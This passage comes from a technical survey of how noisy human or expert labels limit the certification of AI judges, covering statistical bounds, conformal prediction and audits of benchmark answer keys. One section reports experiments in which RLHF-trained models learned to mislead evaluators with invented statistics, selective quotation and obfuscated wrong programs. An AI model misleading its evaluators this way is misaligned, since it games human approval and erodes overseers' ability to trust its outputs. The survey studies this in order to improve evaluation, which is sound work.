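A developer might hope to manage with very few trustworthy labels, perhaps by having a panel of specialists judge a hundred outputs and then using those labels to statistically correct a judge's verdicts on thousands more. Dorner and colleagues worked out how many labels this can save. Their result applies to a model's average score (the share $b$ of tasks on which it succeeds), not to the individual verdicts that an agreement certificate covers.

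Suppose that the developer has a judge's scores on $N$ outputs, and both true scores and judge scores on another $n$. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{judge}_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(\text{true}_j - \text{judge}_j\right)$$

The first term is the judge's average score. The second corrects it by the judge's average error on the small set. The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, but its precision depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the true ones. If $\rho$ is the correlation between them, Dorner and colleagues prove that an optimally weighted version of this estimate is the most precise unbiased one, and that even unlimited judge scores make $n$ true labels worth at most

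$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

The main theorem is that $\rho^2$ is at most one half whenever the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the model's success rate. The judge can then at most halve the number of true labels needed, so a developer who would need 1,000 without a judge still needs at least 500 with one.

The proof uses three numbers: the model's success rate, the share of successes that the judge recognizes, and the share of failures that it recognizes. It maximizes the correlation over all permitted combinations of these. The correlation approaches its limit as the model and judge both approach perfect accuracy, with the judge catching every failure. Suppose the model succeeds on 95 of 100 tasks and the judge is right about 95 of the outputs. In the best case, all five of the judge's mistakes are false alarms, so it flags ten outputs, of which five are real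 failures, and only true labels can show which five. Here $\rho^2$ is about 0.47, which makes each true label worth 1.9 labels without the judge.

Shared errors make matters much worse. Suppose the judge on a yes-or-no task is wrong whenever the model is wrong, and sometimes when the model is right. With only two possible answers, the judge gives the same wrong answer as the model whenever the model fails, so it approves every failure. The gain is then at most 12.5%.

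The theorem assumes right-or-wrong scores, true labels on a random sample of items, an unbiased estimate, and a task on which judging is about as hard as doing. The last assumption matters most. If checking is much easier than doing, the judge can be more accurate than the model, and the limit rises. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each true label could be worth up to four. Better sampling may also help a little. For graded scores, Dorner and colleagues prove the factor of two only for this kind of estimate.

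In experiments with models from 2024, the best possible gain on MMLU with right-or-wrong scores stayed below two, except when the strongest models judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers on MT-Bench, the best possible gain stayed below two for every model. Those models are obsolete, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, so the problem returns with each new model that outperforms the available judges.

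The result also applies to human evaluators. If the majority vote of crowdworkers is less accurate than the model, their labels can at most halve the number of true labels required. An evaluation that needed 1,000 true labels would still need at least 500, and for superhuman outputs nobody may be able to supply that many. If nobody can supply any, $n$ is zero and the correction term cannot be computed.

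### Experiments in which people approved false outputs

Experimenters can count how often people approve false outputs only if they know which outputs are false. The experiments therefore use tasks with known answers and rely on evaluators who are short of time or knowledge. Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar stand-ins for future work, such as tasks that are easy for a specialist to judge but not for a layperson.

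In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models, of 7 billion parameters each, by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches a model to produce outputs that earn high scores from an automatic stand-in for human approval. One task was to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for the choice. The other was to write programs that solve algorithmic problems.

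Thirty-five freelancers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could refer to the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

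| Task and stand-in for approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; scorer trained on human verdicts about such arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions; scorer trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs; the two easiest tests for each problem | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

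The models' correctness hardly changed, but people approved their outputs more often. In the first row, the evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of two-way choices, which is worse than chance and so can't be random noise around the right answer. They put in no less effort with the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the training. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotation. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote.

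Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran part of the training and found serious flaws in it. The scorer never saw the passage, and the model saw only a shortened version, which in 86% to 88% of cases lacked the information needed to answer the question. A model without that information can learn only to sound right. When they supplied the full text and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of correctness. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

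After this critique, the 2024 experiment is weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. But the ceiling argument depends more on the human verdicts. Whatever led the models to write persuasive wrong answers, the evaluators approved about two-thirds of them after the training. This evidence is also limited, because the evaluators had three minutes and an ordinary reader needs about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens. The study therefore shows what people approve when they can't read everything, which is common when reviewing AI output in bulk, but not what they would approve with enough time to read it all.

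*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) suggests why people accept false outputs. People who evaluated language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a model can supply even when its answer is wrong.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI text moves human judgment, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main design, people rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI systems moved the ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. Of the people who began opposed, 48% ended in favor after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

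Policy proposals have no answer key, so nobody in this study approved a false output. But the AI systems and the human persuaders argued for the same proposals, so the AI systems' larger effect on opinions came from the arguments and not from the proposals' merits. Knowledge of the issue gave limited protection, as the AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The advantage over the debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message lengths and writing speeds, so much of it seems to come from the quantity of information. A labeler who reads a model's long defense of its own answer also faces a large quantity of information.

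*EduPanel* (2026) comes closest to the work that certificates depend on, because its participants were experts checking an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted among the ratings and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Nobody had optimized the planted errors to look plausible, so a judge trained on expert approval might make errors that are harder to catch.

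Suppose that 10 of every 100 ratings are false. At these rates, the experts would object to about 4 of the 10 false ratings and 9 of the 90 correct ones. Agreement would be about 87%, close to the judge's true accuracy of 90%, but two-thirds of the objections would be mistaken and the experts would approve nearly 6 of the false ratings. In 77% of comparisons, however, the experts gave a planted error a lower agreement score than a correct rating, so their graded opinions contained information that a yes-or-no label loses.

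## The case that imperfect labels can still certify accuracy

The bounds on judge error allow false labels to fall anywhere, including on exactly the items where the judge makes the same mistake. In practice, labeling errors have causes that produce patterns. A developer who can defend an assumption about the pattern can work out the judge's accuracy from agreement data. That accuracy can be higher than the labelers' own, which agreement alone can never guarantee.

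### When label errors are random

Suppose that each verdict is a choice between two options and that every human label has the same chance $r$ of being false, whatever the item and whatever the judge's verdict on it. Let $w$ be the judge's error rate. The judge and the label differ when exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is

$$d = w(1-r) + r(1-w) = w + r(1-2w)$$

If the judge is right more than half the time, $d$ is larger than $w$, and the agreement certificate understates the judge's accuracy. A developer who knows $r$ can solve for the judge's error rate:

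$$w = \frac{d-r}{1-2r}$$

With $d = 0.12$ and $r = 0.05$, the judge's error rate is $0.07/0.90$, or about 0.078. The judge agrees with people on 88% of items but is right on about 92%.

The same formula turns an agreement certificate into an accuracy certificate. In the earlier example, the judge and the labels disagreed on 12 of 200 accepted items, which gave an upper bound of 8.8% on the disagreement rate. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, the upper bound on the judge's error rate is $(0.088-0.05)/0.90$, or 4.2%. The developer can certify that the judge is right on at least 95.8% of accepted items, although the labelers are right on only 95%.

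With the correction, the judge that is always right can also be certified, even though it fails a 90% agreement target when 15% of labels are false. With 200 accepted items, the upper bound on its disagreement rate is about 19%, which the formula converts into an upper bound of 5% to 6% on its error rate.

The judge's estimated error rate depends on $r$. With $d = 0.12$, it is 10.4% if $r$ is 2% and 4.8% if $r$ is 8%. Overestimating the label noise makes the judge look more accurate than it is, so a careful developer would use a low estimate.

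The independence assumption matters even more. Without it, if the disagreement rate is 12% and the label error is 5%, the judge's error could be anywhere from 7% to 17%, and the corrected figure of 7.8% is near the favorable end of that range. Agreement data can sometimes refute the assumption. In the running example, where $d$ was 5% and label error was 15%, the formula gives an impossible judge error of −14%.

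Often the problem won't be so clear from the data. Suppose that the labelers and the judge both guess on the hardest 10% of items, and that every label on the other items is true. Label error is then 5%. If the judge disagrees with the labels on 12% of all items, the hard items account for 5 points, because two independent guesses differ half the time. The other 7 points are the judge's mistakes on the easier items. The judge is also wrong on half of the hard items, so its true error rate is 12%. The correction to 7.8% is unwarranted because the same items are hard for both the labelers and the judge, even though they share no misconception.

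### Prediction sets calibrated on false labels

Statisticians have studied a closely related problem in conformal prediction, a family of methods that add guarantees to the output of any classifier. For each item, these methods return a prediction set of candidate answers, which might be "cat" and "dog" for a blurry photograph. Set coverage is the share of items whose set contains the true answer, and the developer chooses a target for it, such as 90%. Set coverage is different from an AI judge's coverage, which is the share of items the judge accepts.

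The developer uses the classifier to score how badly each possible answer fits an item, then sets the threshold at roughly the score that 90% of the calibration labels do not exceed. The prediction set for a new item includes every answer that scores at or below this threshold. False labels usually fit badly, so they raise the threshold. This makes the sets larger, so they contain the true answer more often than the target requires.

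Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) observed this effect in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, using CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small photographs, each labeled by about 50 people. They calibrated on one person's label per photograph and treated the majority label as the truth. The single labels differed from the majority on about 5% of photographs. With a coverage target of 90%, the prediction sets contained the majority label for about 93% of photographs, compared with 90% after calibration on the majority labels.

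This is good evidence about mistakes by individual annotators, but it can't show what happens when people share a mistake, because a mistake that most of the 50 annotators made would count as the truth.

Einbinder and colleagues also simulated a ten-class task and made 5% of the training and calibration labels false. Set coverage rose to around 94% when they replaced labels at random, and it stayed above the 90% target when the errors followed the classifier's typical confusions. But it fell below 90% when they relabeled items from the rarest class as the most common one. The classifier had trained on labels with the same concentrated errors, so the false calibration labels probably fitted its predictions well and did not raise the threshold.

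They conclude that correcting for label noise is unnecessary except in "pathological" cases. Yet they describe the rare-to-common pattern as not uncommon in medicine, where an annotator may mark one of the few abnormal scans as normal. Safety review is similar, since dangerous outputs are rare and the serious mistake is to label one safe.

Einbinder and colleagues prove that, for any label noise, there is some scoring rule with which calibrating on the noisy labels gives lower set coverage than calibrating on true ones. So no guarantee can hold for every scoring rule and every kind of noise, and the favorable robustness results need an assumption about either the scoring rule or the noise.

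If a developer knows only that the noise is at most some amount $\epsilon$, a cruder correction works with any scoring rule. The developer runs the usual method with a tolerance of about $\alpha - \epsilon$ instead of $\alpha$. (The 2022 preprint adds $\epsilon$, but this must be a sign error, because a larger tolerance would make the sets smaller.) Here $\epsilon$ is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and noisy labels give to any event, and it is never more than the share of false labels. To reach 90% coverage of the true labels when 5% of labels are false, the developer aims for 95% coverage of the noisy ones. If 10% or more are false, no tolerance remains and every set must contain every answer. The upper limit $d+e$ on judge error uses the same worst-case reasoning. Einbinder and colleagues doubt the correction's practical value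 because the distance is hard to estimate.

None of these results applies directly to a judge that must choose between two options. A set with both options always contains the truth, but it counts as an abstention. Suppose half of the sets contain both options and set coverage is exactly 90%. All the errors are then in the other half, where the judge gives one answer, and 20% of those answers are wrong. An agreement certificate covers only the items where the judge gives one answer, so a result about average set coverage is not enough.

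### Corrections for a known pattern of noise

Later work models label noise explicitly instead of hoping it is harmless. In *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024) derive an exact expression for how much label noise shifts the coverage of prediction sets, and show that it can raise or lower coverage. They then correct for the shift using a table that gives, for each recorded label, the probability that each possible answer is the true one. A variant of the method needs only a confidence range for the table's entries.

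Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, start from a simpler model in which a random answer replaces each label with probability $\epsilon$. Let $F_{\text{noisy}}$ be the share of calibration items whose set contains the recorded label, and $F_{\text{random}}$ the share whose set would contain a randomly drawn answer. True set coverage is then

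$$F_{\text{true}} = \frac{F_{\text{noisy}} - \epsilon\, F_{\text{random}}}{1-\epsilon}$$

This formula generalizes the independent-flip formula. With two options and one answer in each set, $F_{\text{random}}$ is one half. A random replacement changes the label half the time, so $r = \epsilon/2$. Substituting these values gives $w = (d-r)/(1-2r)$ again.

The correction can make a large difference. Penso and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.2 and a coverage target of 90%. With one common scoring rule, uncorrected sets averaged about 500 classes, too many to be useful. Corrected sets averaged 4.8 classes and included the true class 91.9% of the time, while calibration on true labels gave sets of 3.6 classes. Ignoring random noise can therefore waste nearly all the information in a good classifier, just as a very accurate judge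 can fail to qualify for an agreement certificate.

But a known noise model is a strong requirement. *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise* (Penso and Goldberger, 2024) presents a correction, tested on medical images, that also requires the noise level. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to data that arrive one item at a time, again for uniform noise at a known rate. The requirement is easy to meet when someone adds the noise on purpose, for example by randomizing labels to protect privacy, but somebody has to estimate noise that comes from human error.

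The corrections by Sesia and colleagues and by Penso and colleagues also assume that the chance of each recorded label depends only on the true answer, not on the particular item. Under this assumption, labelers are as likely to pass a proof with an obvious gap as one whose gap took a specialist a month to find. That may be acceptable for errors caused by inattention, but it is plainly false for outputs near the limit of what labelers can judge. Penso and colleagues acknowledge that label noise can depend on the item, but their method does not cover that case.

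### Certifying that a classifier beats people

Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, do without a noise rate. They ask whether a classifier is more accurate than the average annotator when nobody knows the true answers. Their method computes an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the classifier's. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, the classifier counts as superhuman, which here means better than the average annotator. (Its outputs need not be beyond people's ability to judge.)

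The upper bound comes from agreement between annotators. If each item has one true answer, two annotators agree whenever both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that an annotator is at least as likely to be right on items that another annotator gets right as on items in general. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs, with each annotator also paired with themselves, turns these products into the square of the average accuracy, so

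$$\text{average human accuracy} \le \sqrt{\text{average agreement between annotators}}$$

If average agreement is 81%, average accuracy is at most 90%. This average includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which inflates the bound when there are few annotators. Xu and colleagues also compute an "empirical" bound that leaves out these self-pairings. It is valid if the annotators are equally accurate, but may be slightly too low otherwise.

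Shared errors do not invalidate this half of the method. Annotators with the same misconceptions agree more often, which only makes the bound overestimate their accuracy.

The lower bound is simpler, since it is just the classifier's agreement with the annotators' majority label. Where that label is true, agreeing with it means being right. Where it is false, the classifier may correct it, repeat it, or make some other mistake. Let $b$ again be the share of items on which the label is false and the classifier is right, and let $s$ be the share of shared errors. Then

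$$\text{accuracy} = \text{agreement} + b - s$$

Accuracy is at least as high as agreement exactly when the classifier corrects at least as many false labels as it repeats. With two options, $s = e-b$, so this requires $b \ge e/2$, the one-half condition of the ceiling argument. The lower bound therefore depends on the assumption that critics of agreement certificates dispute.

Xu and colleagues word their assumption slightly differently, requiring the classifier to be at least as likely to give the true answer as any single false one on items where the majority is wrong. They call this assumption mild because even random guessing satisfies it.

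With three or more options, this wording is too weak if it refers to fixed answers. Suppose the majority's mistakes are split evenly between two false answers, and on those items the classifier repeats the majority's mistake 60% of the time and gives the true answer 40% of the time. It then gives each false answer only 30% of the time, so the assumption holds as worded, but the classifier repeats more errors than it corrects. The proof needs a direct comparison between corrected and repeated errors.

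To test both assumptions, Xu and colleagues generated images that each contained 20 to 40 colored shapes. In one task, people named the most frequent of three colors, and in the other the most frequent of five shapes. Ten crowdworkers labeled 100 images for each task. The researchers knew the true answers because they had generated the images.

| | Color task | Shape task |
|---|---|---|
| Average annotator accuracy | 83.6% | 54.2% |
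| Annotator accuracy when another annotator is right | 85.0% | 58.6% |
| Weaker classifier's accuracy when the majority is wrong | 100% | 57.9% |
| Stronger classifier's accuracy when the majority is wrong | 100% | 89.5% |

Both assumptions held. With enough annotators, the method also certified the stronger classifier as better than people on both tasks.

These tests are small, and they favor the second assumption. The figures for the shape task are consistent with 11 and 17 correct answers on 19 images. More importantly, the classifiers were trained to detect objects in generated images, and they answered by counting what they detected. People miscount crowded pictures for reasons that don't apply to such a program. A language model trained on human writing and human ratings has many more ways to pick up its labelers' mistakes.

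Xu and colleagues then applied the bounds to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three-way task as MNLI. Five annotators had labeled each of its 10,000 test items. The empirical upper bound on average human accuracy was 87.9%, and the upper bound that includes self-pairs was 90.4%. The best language model they examined, SemBERT, agreed with the combined human label on 91.9% of items. They report at least 99.9% confidence that it outperforms the average annotator.

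That confidence covers only sampling error, and only if both assumptions hold. No true answers were available here to check them. Models for this task learn from examples that people labeled in the same way, so some shared error is likely. If the combined label were wrong on 6% of items, and the model repeated the error on 5% and gave the right answer on the other 1%, its accuracy would be 87.9%. The average annotator would probably also be below 87.9%, because people make the shared mistakes too. The model might still be more accurate than the average annotator, but the stated lower bound on its accuracy would be false.

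The comparison itself can also give the reverse of the correct result. Suppose that of 1,000 statements, 800 are easy enough for everyone to judge correctly, while the other 200 play on a popular misconception and each annotator gets each one wrong with probability 60%. In a large panel, the majority is wrong on practically all 200, and so is a judge that always gives the majority's answer.

The average annotator is right on all 800 easy statements and 40% of the others, so human accuracy is 88%. Two annotators agree on 90.4% of statements, which gives an upper bound of 95.1% on human accuracy. The first assumption holds, because annotators are right together more often than they would be by chance. The judge agrees with the majority every time, so the method puts its accuracy at 100% and certifies it as superhuman. Its actual accuracy is 80%, below the annotators' 88%.

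Adding annotators only makes the majority's mistake more certain. Xu and colleagues advise users to collect a few true labels, where possible, to check the assumptions. In this example, a random sample of 50 statements would contain about ten on which the judge and the majority are both wrong, and someone who knew the truth would notice them. Users cannot run this check on outputs that nobody available can judge.

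### Trusted labels for an imperfect judge

Another approach uses a small set of labels that the developer trusts to measure the judge's mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to certify that a language model's failure rate, such as the share of its answers that are harmful, is below a chosen limit. The certificate covers the model being tested, not the judge used to measure it.

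People label a small set of outputs as failures or successes. The judge grades the same outputs, which gives estimates of its true positive rate (TPR), the share of failures it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of successes it flags. The judge then grades a much larger set alone. If the model's true failure rate is $R$, the judge should flag a share of

$$\text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,R$$

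Suppose the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of successes, and the highest allowed failure rate is 10%. The judge would flag 18% of the outputs of a model exactly at that limit. The developer certifies the model only if the observed share of flagged outputs is below 18% by a margin that covers chance variation in the large set and uncertainty about the judge's two rates.

This margin depends mainly on the number of human labels. With 10,000 judge verdicts, 100 human labels (10 of them failures) and a 5% risk of false certification, the formula requires the judge to flag less than about 13% of outputs. Since the judge flags 10% of good outputs, the model would have better than even odds of passing only if its true failure rate were under about 4%. With 1,000 human labels and the same share of failures among them, a true failure rate just under 8% would be enough.

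Feng and colleagues prove that such a test always has less power than one that uses the exact values of the judge's two rates. In their experiments, the test outperformed one that used only the human labels only when the judge was good enough. They say the risk of false certification is controlled for finite samples, but their theorem adds an error term that disappears only as the samples grow.

The method can correct a judge that is worse than the labelers, but it treats the labelers' verdicts as the truth. Suppose 10% of outputs are failures, and half of these are too subtle for people to notice. If the judge flags the subtle failures only as often as it flags good outputs, it flags 14% of all outputs. The developer would then calculate a failure rate of 5%, half the real rate.

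Feng and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the human annotations are "inherent to the certification", and they suggest that future work on subjective tasks may need to treat the truth as unobserved. Their procedure is an answer to the ceiling argument only if the small set is more reliable than ordinary human labels.

### Agreement among several raters

With at least three raters whose mistakes are independent, a developer can estimate accuracy without true labels or a known noise rate. Suppose that a judge and two annotators choose between two options, and that each makes mistakes at a rate that does not depend on the item. Write $a_{J1}$ and $a_{J2}$ for the judge's agreement with each annotator, and $a_{12}$ for the agreement between the annotators. Then

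$$(1-2w)^2 = \frac{(2a_{J1}-1)(2a_{J2}-1)}{2a_{12}-1}$$

If the annotators agree with each other on 90.5% of items and the judge agrees with each of them on 88%, the estimated judge error is 7.8%. The first example gave the same figure, but this calculation does not need $r$ as an input.

This calculation does not detect shared errors. Suppose the judge and both annotators make the same mistake on 3% of items. On the remaining items, their errors are independent and each annotator is wrong 5% of the time. If the judge agrees with each annotator on 88% of all items, the formula gives the judge an error rate of 7.9%, but the true rate is 10.9%. The formula misses almost all of the 3% because the shared mistakes count as agreement in all three comparisons.

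Ranking models requires weaker assumptions than measuring their accuracy. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines what can be learned from AI judges' scores when no true scores exist. For right-or-wrong grading, even a weak judge gives the correct ranking with enough data if it passes correct answers more often than wrong ones, and if the rates at which it passes wrong answers and fails correct ones don't vary between models. Under these conditions, the judge passes more answers from a model that gets more right, but the models' actual success rates remain unknown. With three or more grades, even the ranking can be undetermined, however much data there is.

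The weak point is the requirement that the judge's error rates be equal across models. Suppose model A is right on 70% of questions and model B on 65%. The judge passes 95% of correct answers from both, but only 20% of A's wrong answers and 50% of B's, because B argues more persuasively. The judge then scores A at 72.5% and B at 79.3%, reversing their true order. Wen and colleagues found the same kind of shift in human evaluators, who approved more wrong answers after training had made the answers more convincing. Vossler and colleagues recommend checking how the ranking changes when error rates may differ between models, and they don't let judges grade models from their own family.

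In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) ask a language model whether two responses, such as two summaries, come from the same source document, instead of asking it to judge their quality. Faithful responses to one document share information about it. By a theorem of information theory, a model that only distorts what it knows cannot increase the information its response shares with another response. Under attacks designed to fool the evaluator, this method scored 0.70 to 0.77 at distinguishing faithful from problematic responses, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while ordinary AI judges scored 0.54 to 0.67.

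Robertson and Koyejo point out that the theorem does not cover models that add the same irrelevant material to their responses. This material increases the overlap without improving either response. A misconception shared by both models could have the same effect, since two summaries that misread a document in the same way also share information. The method therefore measures how well responses preserve information, and Robertson and Koyejo treat its link to quality as something to check separately in each domain.

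## Calibrating only on experts, or on people helped by AI

Corrections for label error need either an assumption about how people make mistakes or a small set of labels more trustworthy than ordinary ones. A more direct reply to the ceiling argument is to keep the certification procedure and improve the labelers. If crowdworkers can't tell whether a proof is valid, the developer can ask mathematicians, or give the crowdworkers an AI assistant that points out possible gaps.

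### What expert labels change

Suppose that crowdworkers mislabel 15% of accepted items, that specialists mislabel only 3%, and that the judge disagrees with either group's labels on 5%. The judge could then be wrong on 10% to 20% of accepted items with crowdworkers' labels, but on only 2% to 8% with specialists' labels. This is a large improvement, and it is enough for many tasks.

But the certificate still refers to a label, now a specialist's opinion, so the ceiling remains at the specialists' level. The developer also needs a way to learn that the specialists' label error is 3%.

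Expert labels are expensive. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, people from the relevant occupation compared unlabeled pieces of work, and each comparison took over an hour on average. At that rate, a developer who wants 200 accepted calibration items from a judge with 60% coverage must pay for more than 330 hours of expert time, with only one opinion per item. Stricter targets require more labels. With $\delta$ at 0.1, even if the judge never disagrees with the expert, a 95% target requires at least 45 accepted items and a 99% target requires at least 230.

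Specialists also cover only some items. Suppose a company receives 1,000 outputs a week and has specialists for the fields of 700 of them. It draws its calibration set from those fields and certifies the judge at 95% agreement. The certificate doesn't cover the other 300 outputs, because they aren't exchangeable with the calibration items. If the judge accepts everything, and the specialists err on 3% of the items they label, the judge's error rate over all 1,000 outputs could be from 1.4% to 35.6%, depending mostly on how many of the other 300 it gets right.

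A small budget alone wouldn't cause this problem. If the company had specialists for every field but could afford only 300 labels, it could choose 300 outputs at random, and the certificate would cover the whole stream. Every kind of output needs some chance of reaching an expert. Statisticians often adjust for a change in the mix of items by giving more weight to labeled items of the kinds that have become more common, but this can't help with a field that has no labeled items. The company could make the judge abstain on outputs from such a field, which would keep the certificate valid but leave those outputs unjudged.

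### How often experts agree

Agreement between experts doesn't show how often their labels are wrong, because they may make the same mistakes. But disagreement does set a minimum error rate. When two experts give different answers to a binary question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong.

In *GDPval*, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time on 220 tasks, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. If every comparison had two options and one right answer, the experts' average error rate would be at least 14.5%, half of their disagreement rate. If their mistakes were also independent and equally frequent, each expert would be wrong about 18% of the time. Even a perfect judge would then match a single expert on only 82% of items, so it couldn't be certified at 90% agreement without abstaining on some of them. Under the same assumptions, the automated grader's 66%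 agreement corresponds to an accuracy of about 75%. But some of the disagreement is presumably a matter of preference, since two good reports can differ in style.

Medical evaluations usually test something narrower, whether an answer meets a written criterion. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts HealthBench, a benchmark of this kind, for Japan. Two physicians separately judged 911 items. Their balanced F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights met and unmet criteria equally, was 0.756. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.512. On 52 English-language HealthBench cases, AI graders agreed with physicians somewhat less than physicians agreed with one another.

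Studies of softer skills and business work found similar results. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts who rated conversations for conflict resolution and project management still reached only moderate agreement after several rounds of training. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), fewer than half of the pairs of human graders gave scores within ten percentage points of each other.

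*MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, is the exception. Three human raters checked work from 50 tasks against detailed pass-or-fail criteria and were unanimous on 99.7% of the criteria.

| Source and verdict | People with each other | AI judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| *GDPval*: which piece of work is better | 71% agreement | 66% agreement |
| *JHealthBench-L*: whether an answer meets a medical criterion (English cases) | balanced F1 0.728 | balanced F1 0.667 to 0.674 |
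| *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*: workplace skills | kappa 0.45 to 0.64 | similar |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*: score for business work | 46.7% within ten points | 40% within ten points |
| *MKA*: whether work meets a detailed criterion | 99.8% agreement | 96.2% agreement |

Detailed criteria probably explain much of the difference, because whoever writes them has already made the hard decisions. If a criterion is wrong, all the raters and the judge can agree on a false verdict. High agreement shows that people apply the criteria consistently, which is useful, but it can't show that the criteria are right.

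Researchers often compare a judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, did this on an unusually large scale, with groups of 90 and 45 physicians and 82,500 matched decisions from each group. It treats agreement between physicians as "a realistic reference point" for the judge. That is reasonable if the judge's label is meant to replace one physician's. But a judge can reach the same level of agreement either by being right as often as a physician or by repeating some of the physicians' mistakes.

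Corrections for label noise can handle random errors, so it would help to know whether physicians disagree at random. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) tried to trace the disagreement to its sources, but 81.8% of the variance remained unexplained after accounting for the physician and the criterion. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of this comes from momentary inattention and how much from stable differences of opinion about particular cases.

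### Errors in experts' answer keys

Developers can also calibrate on answer keys that experts wrote in advance. Recent audits found many errors in such keys, even though a key's author has more time than someone grading a stream of outputs, and colleagues often review the key.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organization Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. People then reviewed the set (*Benchmarks in Leipzig*, 2026). The June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. The rate was about as high in the hardest tier, where 19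 of 50 problems needed correction or removal.

An AI-assisted review flagged errors that the problems' authors and vetters had missed, and people decided what to change. The 42% includes errors of every kind, so the share of problems with a wrong answer may be lower.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty members and graduate researchers audit six benchmarks, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test that academic specialists wrote. In that part, the auditors examined the 98 questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, a frontier model. They traced 86 of these failures to a faulty question or reference answer, 4 to the grading, and only 8 to the model. Those 86 questions make up 43% of the 202 in the set.

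Many of the faults are ambiguities. One problem in the benchmark CritPt asked for the energy of a quantum system without specifying a convention, and the two plausible conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. Such an ambiguity harms a certificate as much as a false label does, because a judge that accepts an answer that is correct under the other convention is counted as disagreeing with the label.

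Auditing only the questions that a model failed misses errors the model shares with the answer key, just as rechecking only a judge's disagreements with its labelers misses the errors they share. The auditors of CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions in condensed matter theory, checked every question instead. They found 30 faulty ones, repaired 29 and dropped one, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

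The auditors could see the model's answers, which may have influenced them. The CritPt results are some reassurance. The official solutions weren't available, so the auditors derived their own. GPT-5.6-Sol's answers matched these 82.6% of the time on 56 challenges before anyone repaired a question, compared with a published score of 32.3% on the full set of 70.

Statistical patterns in models' answers can also point auditors to answer keys that may be wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this approach on nine benchmarks, and its expert reviewer found 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed. Some keys treated percentage growth as linear, a mistake that a second annotator might repeat. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) looked at medical exam questions on which twelve models all disagreed with the key, and flagged those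 where at least eight gave the same answer. The strongest models in the study score above the human-expert baseline on two of the four benchmarks, so their shared disagreement with the key deserves attention. But models trained on similar text can also share a misconception, so a clinician needs to decide whether a flagged key is wrong.

These figures describe answer keys for unusually difficult questions, and writing such a key is a different task from judging a finished output. But they show that a developer can't assume a label error of 3% just because experts supplied the labels.

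### Experts who can only rule out an answer

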